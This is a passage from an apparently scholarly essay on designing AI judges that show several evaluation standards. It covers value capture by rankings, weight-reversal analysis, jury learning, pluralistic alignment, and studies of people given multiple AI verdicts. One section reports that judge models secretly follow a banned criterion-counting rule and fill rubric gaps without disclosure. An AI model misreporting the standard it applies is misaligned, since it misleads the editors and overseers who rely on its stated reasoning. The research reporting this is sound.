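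The schools may only have been responding to incentives. The applicants are Nguyen's clearest case of value capture, because many came to assume that the goal was to get into the "best" school and that the ranking determined which school that was. An applicant can instead use a ranking as information. Someone who wants to work on immigration reform might value a prestigious degree for the influence it brings, but still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism well.

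The evidence that rankings changed behaviour is strong. AAUP's *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education* reports that Espeland and Sauder followed online discussions and gathered the impressions of more than two hundred applicants, students, deans, employers and others. It is harder to show that the rankings changed people's values, because applicants who know that employers look at rankings have a reason to follow them even if their own values haven't changed. Nguyen accepts that some applicants were in this position. The claim that value capture harms people rests on a philosophical argument that people learn which goals suit them by pursuing them for a while and noticing how their lives go, but can't adjust a goal that a distant institution defines.

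If every journal used a judge with the averaged weights from the example of papers A and B, authors would learn to aim for a balance that neither evaluator wants. Letting researchers set the weights together would only partly solve this problem. Nguyen describes a campaign to defend a university's humanities departments in which participants chose their own targets. They settled on the number of posts and the diversity of the faculty, and left out creativity because nobody could track it. A rule learned from a community's reviews could also leave out qualities that are hard to track, since it can use only the criteria that reviewers score.

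None of this shows that several scores would prevent value capture. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how much the ranking simplified. Nguyen reports that governments largely ignored the explanation and competed over their positions. If a judge printed one prominent total above a table of alternatives, users might likewise ignore the table and focus on the total. And a fixed menu of three standards still offers people ready-made values, though it gives them more choice.

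Asking people about their priorities before showing any ranking might work better. Lat, in *Make Law School Rankings Great Again*, proposes that *US News* replace its list of the best law schools with a tool that does this. A student who wants to join a large corporate firm could put prestige first, while one who wants to work in public service could put low tuition first. Having to choose would make students do some of the thinking that a single ranking lets them skip, though Lat's proposal does not test this.

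Shared standards fit people's own circumstances less closely than local ones, but Nguyen thinks they are worthwhile for goals, such as vaccination, that need large-scale cooperation. It is harder to see what anyone gains from a worldwide standard for good music. Nguyen calls this mix of shared and local standards value federalism, after the way countries set some laws nationally and others locally. By the same reasoning, journals could share a standard for correct statistics and let each field decide what counts as an original question.

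### False balance and bad standards

Showing several verdicts can suggest that they have equal support. If a judge reported that a proof was valid by one standard and invalid by another, a reader might think that mathematicians were divided when one side had missed an error. Fazelpour and Fleisher answer that the presentation should depend on how well justified the views are. When competing views are equally justified, a judge should give them equal space. When there is a justified consensus, it should show views in proportion to their support, because equal space would exaggerate the support for outlying views.

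This answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to decide whether a consensus is justified. Counting how many specialists agree isn't enough, since they may agree only because they had the same training. The designer has to examine their reasons, and so can't remain neutral about standards.

A related worry is that a multi-standard judge would protect bad standards by listing them beside good ones. A reviewer who favours friends could describe that preference as one more perspective. Fazelpour and Fleisher's advice would exclude that preference, as would the tests for a defensible standard, but somebody has to apply them. A multi-standard judge therefore still depends on a single decision about which standards to include.

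That verdict is at least easier to challenge. An ethnographer who sees the list of standards can object that none of them suits fieldwork, but one who sees only a low total must first work out why it is low. The objection is still serious when the people who choose the list gain from a bad choice, as a company would if it added the only standard on which its own product wins.

### Responsibility for the verdict

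A judge that always gives several verdicts may help people avoid a decision they ought to make. An editor could reject a paper for private reasons and then cite whichever of three verdicts supported the rejection. The developer could blame the editor for choosing the wrong standard, and the editor could blame the developer for offering it.

One reply draws on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument about authority. When a model gives one verdict on a contested question, its developers have already chosen the standard, usually without having to defend it to anyone affected. Showing several standards gives that choice back to an editor whom the author can identify and question. But this works only if the editor has to name the standard and give reasons for using it, preferably before seeing which paper it favours. Without such a rule, showing several verdicts could make it harder to tell who is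 responsible for the decision than showing one.

The reply also assumes that a person is available to choose. A platform that moderates millions of posts can't ask an editor about each one, and training a model requires a reward for every answer. In these cases the organisation has to choose a rule in advance and take responsibility for it. It can still publish the standards it considered and rejected.

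### Human institutions settle meanings too

Courts decide what "vehicle" means in a park ordinance, and examiners decide what counts as a good essay, so if ambiguity collapse is harmful, people were causing that harm for centuries before language models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently. Models are cheap and always available, so one habit of interpretation can affect a huge number of decisions. People may treat a model's polished answer as final when they would think over another person's answer. And human institutions, unlike models, usually have procedures that identify who decided and why, and that let others appeal.

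Their example of the third difference is an American insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. Depending on the prompt, the model could answer yes or no and give a tidy explanation for either. If a judge compares several meanings and publishes the reasons for choosing one, later courts can criticise those reasons or distinguish the case. Courts can also decide a case narrowly and leave the wider question open.

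The argument from scale is the strongest of the three. A harsh examiner affects one group of students, while a model that marks as harshly could affect every student whose school uses it. The second argument is about how readers behave, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues put it cautiously, writing that people's answers are "perhaps" more likely to prompt further thought.

The third reason compares language models with institutions at their best. Many peer reviewers are anonymous and never explain how they weighed originality against rigour. A single-standard judge with published weights, such as *BenGER*, gives a student more to object to than an examiner who writes only a mark. An organisation could add named officials and a right of appeal while the judge still gives one verdict. This reason is therefore a stronger case for disclosing a standard and letting people contest it than for showing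 several.

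## How to build a judge that shows its standards

If a conference published its judge's weights but only one verdict on each paper, authors who disagreed with the weights would have to work out for themselves what verdict other weights would have given. A multi-standard judge shows them the verdicts under several standards, and designers can build one in at least four ways.

| Design | What it could report on papers A and B | What it leaves out |
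|---|---|---|
| Criterion scores and reversal weights | All six scores, and the weights at which the winner changes | Disagreement about the scores |
| Named standards or juries | A wins for the evaluator who favours rigour, B for the one who favours originality | Standards that are not on the list |
| A spread of ratings | The share of reviewers who prefer each paper | Their reasons |
| A verdict with a written dissent | B wins, followed by the best case for A | How many people share the dissent |

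### Finding the weights that reverse a verdict

In the first design, a model scores the work on each criterion and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. The program can find the weights at which the winner changes without knowing what weights anyone uses.

Paper A's lead over paper B is 5r − 3o − 1, where r and o are again the weights on rigour and originality, so A wins when 5r > 1 + 3o. The share of all possible weightings that meet this condition follows from a drawing:

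1. Plot r along the bottom and o up the side. Neither weight can be negative, and together they can't exceed 1, so the possible weightings fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its area is 0.5.
2. The two papers tie along the line 5r = 1 + 3o. This line meets the bottom edge, where o = 0, at r = 0.2. It meets the sloping edge, where r + o = 1, at r = 0.5 and o = 0.5.
3. Paper A wins in the smaller triangle with corners at (0.2, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Its base is 0.8 and its height is 0.5, so its area is ½ × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.
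4. Paper A's share is 0.2/0.5 = 40%.

The program can also show evaluators how far their weights are from the point where the other paper would win. Paper A loses 0.08 points for every 0.01 of weight moved from rigour to originality. The evaluator who favours rigour would have to move 0.175 before B won, and the one who favours originality would have to move about 0.19 the other way before A won. With the average of their weights, a move of less than 0.01 would change the winner.

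Since 1998, decision analysts have used a general version of this method called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). A program draws thousands of weightings at random and counts how often each option comes first. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) calls SMAA an inverse approach because it finds the weights that would put each option first. In an example from *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024), a dean compares students from three perspectives and draws 100,000 weightings for each.

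Reweighting the criteria can show which conclusions depend on the choice of weights. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) compares essays by students and by four language models on a Korean rubric with 16 criteria. The students had the lowest average under every alternative weighting in the study, but the order of the four models changed. A reader who accepts the criterion scores can therefore accept that the students scored lowest without choosing among those weightings, but would have to choose one to rank the models.

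### Why 40% is not the probability that A is better

The calculation treats all six scores as certain, and each evaluator's verdict follows from them exactly. The 40% is the area covered by weightings that favour A. It would be the probability that a weighting favours A only if someone drew the weighting at random, with every weighting equally likely. Editors don't get their priorities this way. For example, if every editor in a field gave rigour more than half the weight, all of them would choose paper A.

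Analysts can assume other distributions of weights, and *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) compares several. Even a modest restriction on the weights can change the result noticeably. For example, if every criterion must have a weight of at least 0.2, paper A's share falls from 40% to 31%.

The share also depends on how the designer divides the criteria. Suppose the rubric splits rigour into sound methods and sound statistics, and paper A scores 9 on both while paper B scores 5 on both. The papers haven't changed, but A's share rises to 68%, because random weightings now give rigour an average of half the total weight instead of a third. A judge should therefore print the condition under which A wins, since the judge can state it without assuming how common each weighting is. It should leave out the percentage or explain it carefully.

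### When the judge can still give one verdict

Evaluators who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose that a judge name a winner only if the same candidate wins under every weighting the users allow. Suppose a journal's editors agree to give rigour between 0.4 and 0.6 of the weight and originality between 0.2 and 0.3, and Paper A's lead ranges from 0.1 to 1.4 across those weightings. The judge can then name A the winner. If some editors would give originality up to 0.4, A's lead could fall to −0.2, and the judge should withhold a verdict or state the extra assumption that produced one.

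This rule treats the criterion scores as given, but people disagree about those too. Pan and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which people rated answers on separate criteria and overall. They looked at cases where one answer was at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. When they used a rater's own criterion scores, the same rater preferred the other answer overall only 0.6% of the time. When they substituted the average of other raters' scores, this rate rose to 28.8% on the same 2,707 comparisons. Substituting one other rater's scores caused a similar rise, so averaging did not explain it.

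So a judge can apply an editor's weights perfectly and still reach a verdict that the editor rejects. An editor who would give paper A only 8 for rigour needs to be able to change that score as well as the weights. Changing the score to 8 would cut A's share of the possible weightings from 40% to 32%.

### Named standards and juries

Many editors would find it easier to recognise a standard than to state their weights, so the second design offers named standards with descriptions, or lets users choose whose judgements to follow. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) describe an early system of this kind in *Jury Learning*, built to decide whether online comments are toxic. The user chooses who sits on the panel, whereas panels of models usually pool whatever verdicts their members give.

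1. A model learns how each of 17,280 people tends to rate comments, using 107,620 comments that five people each had rated from 0 to 4.
2. A moderator fills twelve seats by describing the jurors, for example by gender, race or political affiliation.
3. The program picks people from the data who fit the descriptions, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median result.
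4. It then searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

The last step lets a moderator see whether a verdict depends on one jury seat or would stay the same if several seats changed. The line 5r = 1 + 3o serves the same purpose for weights.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries. On average, the 16 juries they analysed reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Two raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments where the decision was reversed, compared with 37.2% on the rest. Some of the reversals may have come from the prediction method rather than the choice of jurors, since the ordinary classifier was a different model.

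Newer systems can work from descriptions or examples of a viewpoint. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, that combines a general model with models trained on particular communities and uses another model to summarise their answers. The paper's own method trains one small model to give several perspectives. This needs less compute to run, but users can no longer inspect the separate sources of each perspective.

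### Spreads of ratings and written dissents

The third design reports how verdicts vary. It might report that 57% of reviewers would prefer paper B, or list every rating a careful reviewer could accept, as the response sets of Guerdan and colleagues do. A publisher who wants to know how readers will receive a book could use the percentage, while an examiner deciding whether a mark is open to appeal would get more from the list.

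A predicted spread of answers can match a population as a whole and still be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose a certain answer, so half of all the people choose it. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still predict half overall. If the groups were theorists and experimenters, an editor who used the model to find out what experimenters wanted would get the wrong answer.

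The fourth design gives one verdict and adds the strongest case against it. This suits organisations that have to act on the verdict. With the averaged weights, the judge would choose paper B. The dissent could be that paper A's results are more likely to hold up, and that A wins if rigour gets more than half the weight. An editor can check that threshold, but couldn't check general praise of A. The judge should leave out the dissent when no defensible standard supports one.

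### Three meanings of a pluralistic answer

These designs can serve different aims. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which an AI model can represent different values:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
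- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should have more car-free streets. A model could set out the main positions, answer as someone who prioritizes access for people with limited mobility, or reproduce the percentage of residents who hold each position.

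A judge can succeed at one of these kinds of pluralism and fail at another. Suppose 95% of reviewers would reject a paper and 5%, who hold a defensible minority standard, would accept it. An Overton-pluralistic judge would show both verdicts. A distributionally pluralistic judge that gave one verdict at a time would answer "reject" 19 times out of 20, and a judge steered to the minority standard would answer "accept". An editor who mistook one kind of output for another would misunderstand what reviewers in the field think.

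Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition is too weak for a judge of quality, because a bad standard can be popular. They say their definitions don't settle which population or perspectives to include. Like Fazelpour and Fleisher, they would guard against false balance by showing how much support each answer has.

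For benchmarks, they recommend reporting every objective separately and stating any formula that combines them, so that others can propose a different one. They acknowledge that some philosophers think certain values can't be traded off at all. A judge built for those philosophers could show a profile like Scriven's, with no total.

### GrandJury and LLM-FACETS

*GrandJury* (Cho, 2025) proposes a procedure for collecting people's votes on a model's output. An organiser publishes a rubric, and people vote between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). The system stores each vote with its time, the rubric and a code that stands for the voter, so an auditor can trace the score back to individual votes.

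GrandJury gives recent votes more influence. Each new score is α times the old score plus (1 − α) times the average of the new votes. Here α = e^(−λΔt), where Δt is the time since the last votes and λ sets how quickly old votes lose influence. In Cho's example, the old score is 0.72, three days have passed and λ is 0.1, so α is about 0.74. New votes of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.77, which brings the score to about 0.73.

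The system flags an output as ambiguous when the variance of its votes exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. Votes of 1, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.22, would trigger the flag. But the formula measures variance only within one batch of votes. If reviewers who favour rigour all voted 0.9 in January and reviewers who favour originality all voted 0.2 in February, neither batch would trigger the flag, and the falling score would look like a change of opinion. Someone who checked the stored votes would see the split but not the reasons for it.

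Cho released 149 jokes by 31 models for people to judge, but reported no votes on them and no test with users. The vote-analysis software is open source, but the time-weighted scoring runs on a central server, which makes it harder to inspect.

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool for checking a language model's output. It is designed for technical experts, subject specialists, and compliance officers, who need records for regulators, and it can be used by people who can't program. In its jury module, several judge models score the same answer. The user sees each model's score and reasons, the mean or median, the spread, and any outliers, and can export the results. When comparing two answers, the tool can run the comparison with the answers in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

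In one example, a pharmacologist checks a model's answers about drug interactions. When the judges disagree strongly about an answer, she reads their reasons to find out whether it is a valid alternative or an error. The tool shows her where to look, but she still has to identify the cause of the disagreement herself.

The module treats outliers as possible "rogue judges". That makes sense when all the judges should apply the same standard, but it could lead a user to discard the only judge that gave weight to originality. A designer could adapt the module by assigning a written standard to each group of judges and looking for outliers only within each group. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the tool with the specialists and officers it is meant for.

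### One model in several roles

An easy way to build a multi-standard judge is to have one model play a theorist, an experimenter and a practitioner, but the three reviews may differ mostly in vocabulary. The model may also exaggerate the roles. For example, it could object to every experiment when playing the theorist, which few theorists would do.

Group labels predict people's judgements poorly. An ordinary classifier, which made one prediction for everyone, was off by an average of 0.90 points on the five-level toxicity scale. Gordon and colleagues' model was off by 0.81 when given only the raters' demographic groups, and by 0.61 when also given information about each individual. A role based on a group would therefore miss most of what made these raters differ.

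Using different models as judges doesn't guarantee that they will differ in the ways people do, either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judge models with three people on the same items. For task quality, the models agreed with people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other. On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were only 58% and 66%. According to the paper, the models' scores on these rubrics don't vary in the same ways as people's.

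Training may contribute to the problem. Sorensen and colleagues gave opinion surveys to models before and after the training that makes them helpful to users. In nearly every case, the spread of the models' answers was further from that of human answers after training. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently, but a designer should check before assuming so.

The check requires real people, so a designer could ask several theorists to judge papers the model hasn't seen, then compare their verdicts with those the model gives in its theorist role. If the model agrees with theorists no better than with experimenters, the label on its verdict is misleading.

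### Stated standards and actual weights

A judge may show one set of priorities and apply another. Cao and colleagues found that a written rubric doesn't directly control how much weight a model gives each quality. In a simpler test, Pan and colleagues told six models which of two responses was better on each of five criteria, and instructed them to name a winner only if no two criteria favored different responses. The instructions explicitly banned picking a winner by counting criteria.

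With step-by-step reasoning turned off, all six models handled every clear case correctly. But in the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Of these choices, 577 stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. All 577 went to the response that won more criteria, so the models behaved as if they were following the banned rule.

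Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in this test, leaving 2 violations in 9,720 judgements. But these models were given the comparisons on each criterion. GPT-6.1-sol was also tested on 400 conflicts where it had to read the responses itself and the rubric specified no trade-off. In 29.8% of them, it named a winner without stating the trade-off it had assumed. Better reasoning helps a model follow a rule, but someone still has to choose which criterion takes priority.

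Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when a judge fills a gap in the rubric without saying so. Checking verdicts alone won't always expose it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied whether models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one field, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed widely in how closely they followed the intended process, so you couldn't tell from their decisions whose values they were applying.

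The safest response is to separate scoring from weighting, so that the totals always follow the published weights. The model scores each criterion without naming a winner, and a program applies the weights. The model could still give a paper a higher score for rigour because it rates the paper highly overall, so the designer should test whether changing only a paper's originality also changes its rigour score.

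### Do people decide better with several verdicts?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether editors, examiners or funders make better decisions when a judge shows them verdicts under several standards. In the closest experiments, people received several pieces of AI advice on questions that had better and worse answers.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided a case without advice.

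| Advice | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommendation | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

The only statistically significant difference was between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid, so the experiment doesn't show that one recommendation is better than several options. It does suggest a risk in offering several. The AI's advice on these difficult cases was poor, and always following its single recommendation would have led to the optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw one recommendation often improved on bad advice by choosing a neighbouring treatment. Those who saw several options tended to pick one from the list, whether or not the list was good.

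Some physicians also found the options confusing, and one wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The system had ranked all the options by one standard, predicted risk of death, so the physicians couldn't see different priorities behind them. Labels such as "best if rigour matters most" might reduce the confusion or just give users more to read.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people in an online experiment advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. Participants made better decisions with three advisers than with one on the income and dating tasks, but their decisions with five were not significantly better than with one on any task.

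A single dissent made people less likely to follow a wrong majority, but also less likely to accept correct advice. On the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers gave the wrong one, and 60% of the time when one adviser dissented. When participants started with the wrong answer and the majority was right, the share who switched fell from 90% without a dissent to 46% with one.

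With five advisers, participants improved on their first answers when the panel split four to one, but not when it split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion. The three-to-two cases may also have been harder, and a majority of three is less informative than a majority of four, so participants had less to gain from the advice. A designer could reasonably start with two or three standards and put the rest behind a link, but these results don't establish how many standards are best to show for judgements of quality.

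People may welcome disagreement that appeals to their own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), some participants preferred an AI adviser that recommended the option they opposed but justified it with values they shared. If an editor preferred paper A and cared most about rigour, such an adviser would argue for paper B by pointing to a weakness in A's evidence, not by praising B's originality. The study measured which advisers people chose, so it can't show whether the advice changed their minds or improved their decisions.

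A direct test would randomly assign editors to see one verdict, several named verdicts, or one verdict with a dissent. The editors' decisions would have no agreed right answer, so researchers could instead measure whether editors noticed planted errors, could state the standard they had used, and applied it consistently to later papers.

### Who chooses the list

Whoever chooses the standards can decide the outcome before the judge reads anything. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately leave a relevant group off a jury. They hold the organisation that uses the jury responsible for every decision, and recommend that it publish the composition of its juries and let the public try others. They compare objections to a jury with the challenges American lawyers can make when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds.

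Choosing standards by population also requires deciding how narrow each population should be. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a national average and the average for one age group are different targets, even if both come from the same survey. Smaller groups describe people more precisely but leave fewer respondents to learn from. A journal that wanted a standard for "early-career qualitative researchers in Kenya" might have reviews from only three of them, and the judge would present those three people's habits as the view of the whole group.

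If a language model sets the weights, the designer still has to make a choice that can change the result. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model decide which criterion in each pair is more important, then converts its answers into weights. The method treats the more important criterion in every pair as a fixed number of times more important, and the designer picks that number. Suppose the model ranks rigour above originality and originality above significance. With a ratio of 2, the weights are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and paper A wins. With a ratio of 1.2, they are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.29, and paper B wins.

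A conference could instead draft its list from the reviews it already has, by looking for groups of reviewers who weigh the criteria differently. It could publish a description of each group's standard, drop any that fail the tests for defensibility, and let authors propose additions before the next round of submissions. Fixing the list in advance would stop the organisers from adding a standard to rescue a particular paper.

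Combining two of the designs, so that the judge shows the criterion scores beside its named standards, would make omissions less serious. An author whose standard is missing could enter other weights and see the result. But changing the weights can't account for a criterion that the judge never scored. An ethnographer who values richness of context could try every point in the triangle for papers A and B and still not find out which paper has more of it.
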